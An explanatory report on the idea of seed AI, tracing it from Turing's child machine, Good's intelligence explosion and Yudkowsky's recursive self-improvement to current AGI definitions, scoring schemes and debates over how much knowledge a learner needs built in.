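# Seed AI: a system that could learn any task but cannot yet do them

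## What a seed AI is and where the idea came from

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts with little skill but is designed to become highly capable by learning, rewriting its own program, or both. The name was in use by 1999, but the idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Seed AI matters to the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like breadth, because it is hard to classify a system that can do almost nothing now but might eventually do almost anything.

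A system's competence is what it can do now, without further training or redesign. Its learning potential is the range of tasks it could come to do, given stated amounts of time, data, computation and outside help. For example, a bright eighteen-year-old who has just left school cannot wire a house, keep a company's accounts or set a broken bone, but she could learn to. A machine that welds car doors without a fault is better at welding than she is, but nobody can teach it to do anything else. Both would score zero on a test of wiring, yet an employer who needs an electrician in four years' time would take on the school-leaver. The stated amounts are part of the definition because "it could learn anything" means very little unless we know how long the learning would take and how many teachers it would need.

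A seed AI is like a school-leaver in that it has yet to learn the tasks it could do, but it starts with less, since a school-leaver can already read, talk and reason. Low scores at the start need not mean that it is badly designed, because designing a system to learn many tasks can make it worse at any one of them. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. Other things being equal, it would not have become champion if its designers had also built it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

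### From the child machine to the intelligence explosion

The British mathematician Alan Turing came to the idea by considering how much work it would take to write a program that could play the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation (Turing, 1950). He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand a day himself. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50) if they discarded nothing, so he thought a faster method was desirable.

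His alternative was to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer would only need to supply the starting state. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, which would make the program short. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) estimated that this teaching would take some fraction of one adult's time over twenty years, which is less than 1 percent of the work of programming the adult mind directly.

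The teacher would train the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes whatever the machine did just beforehand less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Turing had taught a machine of his own a few things this way, though he did not consider the experiment a real success. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who could learn a poem only by guessing its words, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. So the machine would also need a language in which the teacher could state facts and give orders.

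Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The machine learns but does not improve its own design. Turing also asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules determine how it will react to everything that ever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules stay the same, while learning changes lesser rules that are only temporarily valid. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

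In a lecture at IBM, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), the statistician I. J. Good argued that once people had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He suspected that no artificial brain would be of much use until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many. Turing had already made a similar comparison to a nuclear reaction. He wrote that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own, like an atomic pile too small to sustain a reaction, and he asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical".

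People usually cite the version in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes the central passage. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it could presumably improve on itself. Its successors would do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion", and people would never need to invent anything again.

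The early steps follow almost directly from the definition, but the last step, the explosion, does not. A machine that designs better than people can be expected to produce one improved successor. An explosion needs a long run of successors, each able to find the next improvement, and models of self-improvement differ on when that happens.

Yampolskiy presents Good as echoing Turing's approach, which is only partly true. Turing's child machine starts out less capable than any adult and improves because someone teaches it, while the machine in Good's 1965 paper is more capable than any adult from the start. In his 1959 lecture, Good required less of the machine, which only had to be able to design a better one.

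The same lecture contains a definition of learning that connects the two men's ideas. Good said that a system with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, which he labelled type II, and a system might learn to improve that too, and so on. A child machine with fixed basic rules may reach only the lowest of these levels. The people who later wrote about seed AI wanted a machine that could keep reaching higher ones.

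### The name and its three meanings

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. In November 1999 a member of a mailing list dismissed the fear that a "seed AI" might turn on humanity, and compared the idea to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky (1999), in a reply with the subject line "Re: AI", said that he had invented the term and that it instead meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. Such an AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it exhausts the available hardware or can create nanotechnology. His definition does not require the AI to start out ignorant, although many readers now take that for granted.

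In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) restated the definition of a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves its own ability to make improvements, so each round can help the next.

A year later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) described how a seed would grow. It argued that evolution cannot plan ahead, so every part of an animal's mind had to be useful when it first appeared. General intelligence came last, when our ancestors were already very complex. Human designers can plan, so they could begin with a crude version of every necessary part, get the parts working together, and then use whatever intelligence the whole had to help build the rest. The AI would then develop from a primitive general intelligence into a complex one, though "primitive"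 here does not mean simple in structure.

Yudkowsky expected that a young AI would understand only small pieces of itself, and could improve them only where its programmers supplied a clear measure of success. He did not present the seed as a way to avoid the hard problem of building general intelligence, because self-improvement brings no benefit until the AI has some intelligence to do it with.

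His paper was due to appear in the same collection on artificial general intelligence as the chapter by Voss, who used the term with a different emphasis. For Voss, the essence of seed AI was a limited, carefully chosen set of initial abilities that lets a system greatly increase its knowledge and skill through self-directed learning. Only in a later phase would the system understand its own design well enough to improve it on purpose. The introductory articles of AISafety.info define a seed AI differently, as any AI with enough AI-programming ability to set off recursive self-improvement that could lead to superintelligence. Such an AI might not need to be an AGI first.

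The term "seed AI" can refer to a general learner that begins with little knowledge, a program that rewrites itself, or an AI that is good at programming AI. One system could be all three, but each can exist without the others.

Turing's child machine is only a general learner. It could in principle learn arithmetic, English and chess while the basic rules its maker wrote stayed the same, and it would not need to learn what a program is. Humans similarly learn thousands of trades without being able to edit their own neurons.

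Yampolskiy cites computer viruses that change their own code to escape detection as an example of programs that rewrite themselves without learning. The code looks different each time but does the same thing. He also describes a program that makes source code run faster and is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gains stop. That program has improved itself but can still do only one job. Neither case meets Yudkowsky's definition, which requires the program to understand itself and to grow more intelligent. A chess program that could analyse and recode its own search method would come closer, but it might get better at chess for years without learning any other task, such as reading a newspaper.

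An AI might write excellent machine-learning code but be unable to follow a recipe, hold a conversation or retain anything from one day to the next. This AI would not be a general learner, but it could build one without rewriting itself, by writing a separate successor, testing it and handing the work over. People who worry about AI risk find the programming sense useful because such a system could have very large effects while still failing most tests of general ability.

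Writers also disagree about how capable a seed AI is at the start. The entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes a program that would probably have minimal intelligence at first and would reach the human level only after many rounds of rewriting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a seed AI that is already "sufficiently advanced" when it starts. Bostrom (2009) used the idea in *Superintelligence* to explain how roughly human-level machines could become superintelligent. A forecast of when seed AI will arrive is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which of these systems it concerns.

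This report focuses on the general learner because it has the widest gap between what it can do now and what it could learn to do. The report also covers self-rewriting, as one way such a learner might grow.

### How present-day systems learn

For decades nobody managed to build a child machine. Hall reviewed fifty years of attempts and found that programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area fixed in advance, while programs with wider scope "learned" only when someone programmed them. Large neural networks have since blurred that distinction, because one network can learn law, chemistry and French from the same mass of text. But most of that learning takes place before anyone uses the system.

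A neural network's parameters are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The network receives an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and predicts what comes next. A training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions become good, and the parameters hold what the network has learned.

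Developers usually stop there and release a frozen model, whose parameters don't change while people use it. They can later fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as a hospital's records or a company's code.

A frozen model can still learn in a weaker sense, from examples in the prompt (the text a user gives it). If the prompt explains five invented words, the model can use them correctly for the rest of the conversation. But its parameters don't change, so the next conversation begins without the words unless a person or the software around the model supplies them again. With continual learning, the system would keep what it learns during use without erasing what it learned before.

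As early as 2002, Voss complained that many AI systems learned everything in one batch and could not adapt afterwards without reprogramming or retraining. The school-leaver, by contrast, keeps most of what she learns from one day to the next. What a frozen model could learn depends on how much help it is allowed. With only a prompt, it can learn what fits in the prompt and what its existing parameters can use. If a team of engineers can also fine-tune it, it may be able to learn much more, but the engineers then do part of the work of learning by choosing the examples and running the training.

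## Definitions of general intelligence: what a system can do and what it can learn

A frozen model that knows a great deal and a new seed AI that could learn a great deal might each count as AGI, depending on the definition. Capability-based definitions require a system to perform some range of tasks at a set level, while learning-based definitions require only that it be able to learn the tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd lists four definitions as among the most prominent. All four are capability-based, and a new seed AI would meet none of them.

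### Sorting the definitions on a grid

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first separates AI that can already do tasks from AI that can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything humans can do that is important. A machine that could take over any paid job tomorrow would fall under "do" and "anything humans can do that is important". A machine that could learn to navigate by echoes as well as a bat does would go beyond the range of tasks humans can do.

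Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Usability depends on present performance, so the definition is mainly about what a system can do, and the range of tasks is roughly anything humans can do. But it also requires learning, so a system that started with all its knowledge and could never add to it would not qualify.

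Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin and which came out in 2007. The book described AGI systems as able to solve a variety of complex problems and to learn to solve new ones that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". The definition thus covers both sides of the first axis. A new seed AI would lack the first ability but might have the second. The definition is harder to place on range, because "a variety" could mean ten problems or ten thousand, and it does not mention humans.

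OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition has the narrowest range of the four and covers only what a system can do, without mentioning learning. A system that learned nothing after its release could therefore meet it, as long as the work stayed the same or its developer kept retraining it.

In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which rates a system by how many tasks it can do and how well it does them. As Todd summarises the scheme, a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent one beats everybody. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, and Todd counts learning from long experience among these. Even so,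 the scheme defines general intelligence by what a system can do rather than what it can learn. Because it compares systems with skilled people, it gives a low rating to a system that could learn the tasks but hasn't yet. By the same standard, a school-leaver who has never wired a house would rank below nearly every working electrician, however quickly she could learn the trade.

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. (Their abstract is less demanding and mentions only the important things that humans can do.) The definition is about what a system can learn, so a seed AI could meet it before it had done anything useful. The proposal is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence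 by how efficiently a system acquires skills.

| Definition | Do or learn | Range of tasks | A seed AI on its first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Mainly do | Nearly anything that needs a human mind | Fails |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Both | A variety of complex problems | Fails the first half, may pass the second |
| OpenAI Charter | Do | Most economically valuable work | Fails |
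| *Levels of AGI* (2023) | Do | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Fails |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence (2026) | Learn | All human tasks, plus useful ones beyond them | Could pass |

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that learning-based definitions are easier to test, because checking whether a system can do everything requires an ever-growing list of tasks, while checking whether it can learn only requires measuring how fast it picks up new skills. This is only partly right, because someone still has to choose the skills, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful enough to count. Speed also doesn't capture the range of skills a system can learn, which they treat as part of adaptability. A system that learns ten tasks in an hour each but can never learn an eleventh would do very well on their measure.

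### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, used both kinds of definition in a 2005 article. He proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test", in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his sample of jobs, which includes roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. The sample came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, so machines that could do 300 of them would score about 20%.

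Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things". Later in the article he relaxed the test slightly. According to *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he now required only the capability to automate the jobs, not that anyone had already automated them, partly because many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips had.

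All of this concerns what a system can do, but Nilsson's plan for passing the test relied on what a system can learn. In a summary quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he argued for "educable systems" that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do, rather than a special-purpose system for each job. The starting system would have "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities". He probably meant that it would need many general abilities, including the ability to improve through learning, but would contain little or nothing specific to any job. Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list the education of simple, childlike programs as one of six approaches that AI had tried, with Turing's child programme as an example. He did not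 predict which approach would win.

The plan matters because the test does not distinguish an educable system from a collection of specialized programs. Suppose one company builds 1,500 separate programs, one for each job on the list, and another builds a single system and teaches it all 1,500. Both score 100 percent. MIRI describes a similar patchwork, which it calls a "Kludge AI", and denies that it would have general intelligence, partly because what it learned in one area might not help it in another. To add another job, the first company would have to write a new program, while the second could teach the job to its existing system.

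Adams and colleagues wrote that engineers would have to reprogram much of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, to use its technology in insurance or a call centre. They compared this to a person needing brain surgery before every new kind of task. Their first requirement for an AGI design was therefore that new tasks must not require reprogramming.

Nilsson's reply to the complaint about difficulty also overlooks that no single human does all of those jobs, even though humans collectively do. MIRI's writer doubted that any one person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs, but thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. If the employment test measures present performance, every individual human fails it. People count as generally intelligent only if the examiner also considers what they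 could learn, which is the side of the grid that the test leaves out.

The two kinds of definition overlap, because learning is something a system can do. MIRI also describes Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. The examiner observes only what the robot does, but the robot can't pass without learning. Someone who prefers a capability-based definition can therefore include learning among the capabilities, but still has to decide how much weight to give it.

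### Learning as one ability among ten

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It divides cognition into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human ability tests. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

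The scheme describes many small tasks, such as recalling the gist of a story or working out a hidden rule from feedback. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do them. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so the school-leaver could do well on their test while scoring zero on many of Nilsson's jobs.

Learning appears mainly under long-term memory storage, described as the capability to continually learn new information. It has three parts: linking previously unrelated things, remembering meaningful material such as stories and events, and remembering things word for word. The task most like learning a trade is one of three items in the first part, and it requires the system to acquire a procedure, retain it and carry it out on cue. On-the-spot reasoning also includes an "adaptation" task, in which the system must infer a rule for sorting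 things from feedback on whether each answer was right. So the ability that defines a seed AI accounts for 10 points in 100, plus a small share of another 10.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57 percent. Both got zero for storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute the zero to the models being frozen after training. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. A model could partly make up for being frozen by keeping a very long conversation in its context window, but Khoja and Hiscott did not think that would work over weeks or months.

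Those scores are out of date, and newer ones are hard to find. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Earlier that year, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher, especially on memory, when run inside software that let it work as an agent, but he gave no number and doubted that it would reach 100 percent.

Burnell and colleagues published the other scheme in March 2026. It also has ten parts, which they call faculties. One is called learning, the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction. Seven others are perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties.

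The procedure has three steps. First, the testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished ones, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty.

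The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, so a system that beat 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 5 percent at learning would have both scores reported. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. However, the three systems they profile are invented, and they wrote that several faculties, including learning, still lacked good tests.

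### Scoring a frozen expert and a seed

Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme uses equal weights, so we can calculate scores for two imaginary systems. The first, a frozen expert, is perfect at everything except storing new memories. The second, a seed AI, reasons, remembers and perceives as well as any educated adult but has no general knowledge, cannot read or write, and knows no mathematics. The table lists their scores beside the published scores of the two real models.

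| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Frozen expert | Seed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
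| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **90** | **70** |

The frozen expert scores 90 percent, and the seed scores at most 70 because it loses 30 points for what it has not yet learned. In practice the seed would score lower, because a system that knows no words would also fail the tests of naming common objects (retrieval), writing down speech (auditory), and reading and writing quickly (speed).

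If both systems then spend four years with good teachers, the frozen expert still scores 90, because it retains nothing it is taught. The seed overtakes the expert once it has gained more than 20 of the 30 points it was missing. Ranking the two systems by their scores on the first day would therefore mislead anyone who needed a worker four years later, though it would be right for someone who needed a chemistry question answered that afternoon.

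Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that they set out to measure present ability, and that neither system reaches 100 percent. The frozen expert could not even score above 95 percent, because that requires at least half marks for storage, even if a model is perfect at everything else. Khoja gave even odds that some public model would pass 95 percent by the end of 2028, and he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident. But a score of 90 percent can make a system seem closer to AGI than it is, because if the missing tenth is the ability to learn, it may be the hardest part. Khoja and Hiscott thought that storage needed a breakthrough, while ordinary engineering would probably fix the other gaps.

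A summary figure for an AI system's abilities can depend heavily on whether it includes long-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how AI use may affect human thinking, sorts GPT-5's scores on eight of the abilities into a reasoning group and a knowledge group. With the two long-term memory abilities in the knowledge group, GPT-5 earned 66 percent of that group's points. Without those two abilities, the figure rose to 96.7 percent, and the paper's estimate of GPT-5's overall ability relative to a human's rose from 0.54 to 0.72.

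### Alternatives to the plain average

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That makes sense for a shopping basket but less for a mind, in which some abilities depend on others. Khoja and Hiscott themselves wrote that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this objection into a formula. It uses the generalised mean, in which a number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the mean is

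((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, the plain average is 62.5, the geometric mean is 50, the harmonic mean is 40 and the lowest score is 25. Fourati's measure averages the means for all values of p from −1 to 1.

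On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 percent to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 to 24. (Fourati used 58 for GPT-5's total, but the published figure is 57.) Fourati supports the 24 percent figure by noting that it is closer to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where the best version of GPT-5 scored about 18 percent. This is weak support, because a model could get much better at puzzles without getting any better at storing memories.

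Another problem with the formula is that a single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, however high the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with a tiny number, in effect one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Using one hundredth instead would give about 39 percent. The result for a model with a missing ability therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured.

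Fourati's measure also scores the seed below the frozen expert. The expert drops from 90 percent to about 38, while the seed drops from 70 to about 22 because it has three zeros and the expert has only one. The formula treats all gaps alike, even though the seed could fill its own by going to school and the frozen expert would need engineers to fill its one gap.

Weighting abilities unequally might be a better remedy. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that some abilities matter more because others depend on them. For example, a system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, while a slow system can still learn and reason if it has enough time. Reynolds would base the weights mostly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities support the others. His example weights range from 14 percent for reasoning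 to 6 percent for speed.

These weights make the problem worse. Storage gets only 7 percent, so the frozen expert's score rises to 93. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics together get 38 percent, so the seed's score falls to 62. This is probably because the human data show how abilities vary between people, and almost everyone who takes such tests can form lasting memories. The data therefore contain little information about a mind with no storage. Reynolds acknowledges that correlations in people are a substitute for the experiment he would prefer, in which researchers weaken one ability and see which others fail. He offers the weights only as a starting point.

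Reynolds objects to testing a system only once, because one that scores 70 percent today might score 30 percent in a new session tomorrow. He also suggests a separate durable-learning index, for which testers teach the system something, wait, and check in a later session whether it has retained it without outside support. The frozen expert would score about zero on this index, while the seed could score very well.

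A lot then depends on what counts as outside support. If the frozen expert's software saves notes and adds them to the next day's prompt, it may pass a memory test the model alone would fail. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes, because they think testers should evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools. Reynolds would first ask whether the notes extend an ability the system has or replace one it lacks. The distinction hardly matters to an employer who only needs the expert to remember a customer's address. It matters more if the expert has to learn a new trade, because the notes can help only as far as the frozen model can use them.

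## What must be built in before a system can learn

Saved notes help only a system that can already use them. Likewise, a new seed AI must already contain whatever it needs to learn from its first lesson. Turing hoped this would be very little. In a recording published by Aurra Studios (2021), the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman called Turing's comparison of a child's brain to an empty notebook a blank-slate view of the mind.

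How much must be built in matters because Turing's plan was attractive on the assumption that a child's program would be short. If it had to be nearly as long as an adult's, educating the machine would save little work. Later AI researchers gave several reasons to expect the child's program to be long.

### Minds with many parts

Yudkowsky planned to start a seed with a crude version of every necessary part because he saw the parts of a mind as similar to organs. Removing a person's heart stops the whole body instead of making it slightly less efficient. Similarly, a mind without memory or perception might have no general intelligence at all, rather than a weaker form of it. He therefore thought that even a primitive seed could not be simple.

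Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about evolution. If an eye needed five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each gene occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Natural selection can therefore build such a system only if nearly every member of the species ends up with all the genes for it. So a brilliant person and a dull one share almost all their mental machinery, and Yudkowsky thinks AI designers should study what they share.

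He accuses the field of "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain intelligence as a few equations explain motion. Designers with this hope tend to leave out parts that look irrelevant. For example, part of the human brain seems to specialise in recognising faces, which a young AI would hardly need. But evidence from people with brain damage suggests that the same region helps us learn other very fine visual skills, so a designer who left it out might lose more than expected.

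This is good evidence that human intelligence has many interdependent parts. It is weaker evidence that programmers must supply them, because a system might develop its parts as it learns. The computer scientist Seymour Papert made a similar point against the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that much of the mind's structure was innate. *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* recounts his example of a perceptron, a very simple neural network, that learned to count the shapes in an irregular pattern. It came to use a theorem of Euler's that nobody had built into it. If you walk once around the edge of a shape without holes, your turns add up to 360 degrees, so the total turning along all the edges, divided by 360, gives the number of shapes.

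A large language model's parameters start as random numbers. Training on text gives the model grammar, arithmetic and a great deal of knowledge, although no programmer wrote a separate part for any of these. But training does not give it lasting memory of what it learns during use, so some parts of a system can develop through learning, while others may need a designer.

### Learning at the edge of what is known

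Douglas Lenat had a different reason to doubt that a seed could start out nearly empty. In the 1970s and 1980s he wrote two programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. The first, AM, began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules for finding interesting new ones. The second, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time on half a dozen subjects. Their discoveries surprised him, but both programs eventually stalled.

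In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued that the programs stopped learning because they knew too little at the start. They had expected computing time to be the limit, and they thought the programs probably had enough methods. They compared each program to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the trees to set them alight. A learner that knows little, they argued, cannot easily tell which of its new generalisations are worth keeping, so it learns slowly.

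Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their wider evidence from programs that did expert work, such as Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, Dendral would have had to consider 42,867,912 structures if it used only the limits of three-dimensional space. Rules about chemical bonds and laboratory measurements cut the number step by step to a single candidate. Lenat and Feigenbaum then reasoned that learning is itself a task, so knowledge should help with it just as much. This is plausible, but Dendral shows only that knowledge helps a program solve chemistry problems, not how the program could best obtain that knowledge.

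Under one proposal, people would have to write in a store of common knowledge, called the "seed", by hand. It would hold facts such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. The seed was estimated to need just under a million entries, which would take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. One way to reach such a figure was to assume that a person forms four lasting memories an hour, which makes 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. Once the seed was large enough, the system was expected to learn faster by reading, and then to do its own research after it had caught up with human knowledge.

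Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) wrote that most learning "occurs at the fringe of what we already know". He saw only two ways for a machine to know enough to learn like this. One was to copy everything evolution has wired into a baby, give the machine a suitable body and let it grow up. The other was Cyc, which by then had about half a million entries. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was "September 1, 1994", and he expected Cyc to have a hundred times as many entries by the end of that year and then to learn mostly on its own.

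That date passed without the change he expected. By the time he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, the Cyc project had been working on the problem for close to forty years. His estimate of what people know had also grown. The 1987 paper put it at about a million entries, but two years later he said a six-year-old knows about a billion things, compared with ten thousand for Eurisko.

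Language models have since acquired much of this common knowledge from text, without starting from a hand-written store. Lenat and Feigenbaum seem to have been wrong that a system could not learn by reading until people had hand-coded knowledge into it, but they were right that knowledge speeds up learning. An untrained network needs far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a trained model can pick up five invented words from a single prompt. An empty seed can therefore learn, but the early stages may take an enormous amount of experience.

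### McCarthy's well-designed child

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked in his memo *Locke* (1979) whether a machine could do without innate ideas and get all its information from its senses and from reflection, as the philosopher John Locke believed people do. In *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), McCarthy argued that what a child learns depends on mental structure it already has. For example, a child is probably built to interpret what it sees as objects that continue to exist when out of sight.

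In slides for a later talk with the same title, McCarthy (2007) listed what a robot child should have from the start:

- It should distinguish how things look from how they are, and connect flat images with solid objects.
- It should see motion as continuous, recognise the parts of an object and understand that actions have effects.
- It should treat kinds of things, such as lemons, as having properties it has yet to discover.
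- It should be able to plan backwards, so that if A requires B and B requires C, it does C first.
- It should have focused curiosity and be able to examine its own thinking.

His main evidence came from an experiment with two-month-old babies, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993. Some of the babies watched an object go behind a screen and a second object come out the other side, as if the first had knocked it. They watched until they were bored. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed two versions. In one, the first object hit the second. In the other, it stopped short, and the second object moved anyway. The babies looked longer at the second version, which suggests that it surprised them. A control group that had not seen the first part looked at both versions for equally long, so the second version was not simply more interesting.

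McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. The experiment shows that they have such expectations very early, but a two-month-old could have learned them by looking at things. Psychologists disagree about how much is there at birth. *How to build a baby* (2011), a reply to a theory by Susan Carey, argues that children gradually construct even the supposedly innate understanding of agents, meaning beings that act.

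Even if babies have this knowledge at birth, a machine might not need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* gives an evolutionary reason to expect innate knowledge, which is that learning takes time and can be dangerous when survival depends on the lesson. But a robot in a simulation can fall off a cliff ten thousand times without being harmed. McCarthy claimed only that built-in knowledge would work better in a machine than a blank slate, and he was willing to bet that a blank-slate machine would take a long time to work out that solid objects exist.

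Sloman, in *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, took up McCarthy's idea but proposed to work out what is innate by reasoning backwards from what a child of two to five can do, rather than deciding in advance. One series of tests involves a box on a high shelf. The child climbs a ladder to fetch it, moves the ladder if it is in the wrong place, explains why, builds a ladder from parts, and refuses to climb if the rungs are loose. Once researchers know what kind of mind can do all this, they can ask what a newborn would need to develop into one. This is slower than drawing up a list, but researchers are less likely to build something in merely because it seems obvious.

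### S1, a seed that learned by watching

McCarthy's list includes curiosity but little else about what the child should want, and a system without goals has no reason to use what it knows. A team led from Reykjavik University gave its system goals as well as knowledge. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the design, AERA, and a prototype, S1, which learned to hold a conversation by watching two people have one.

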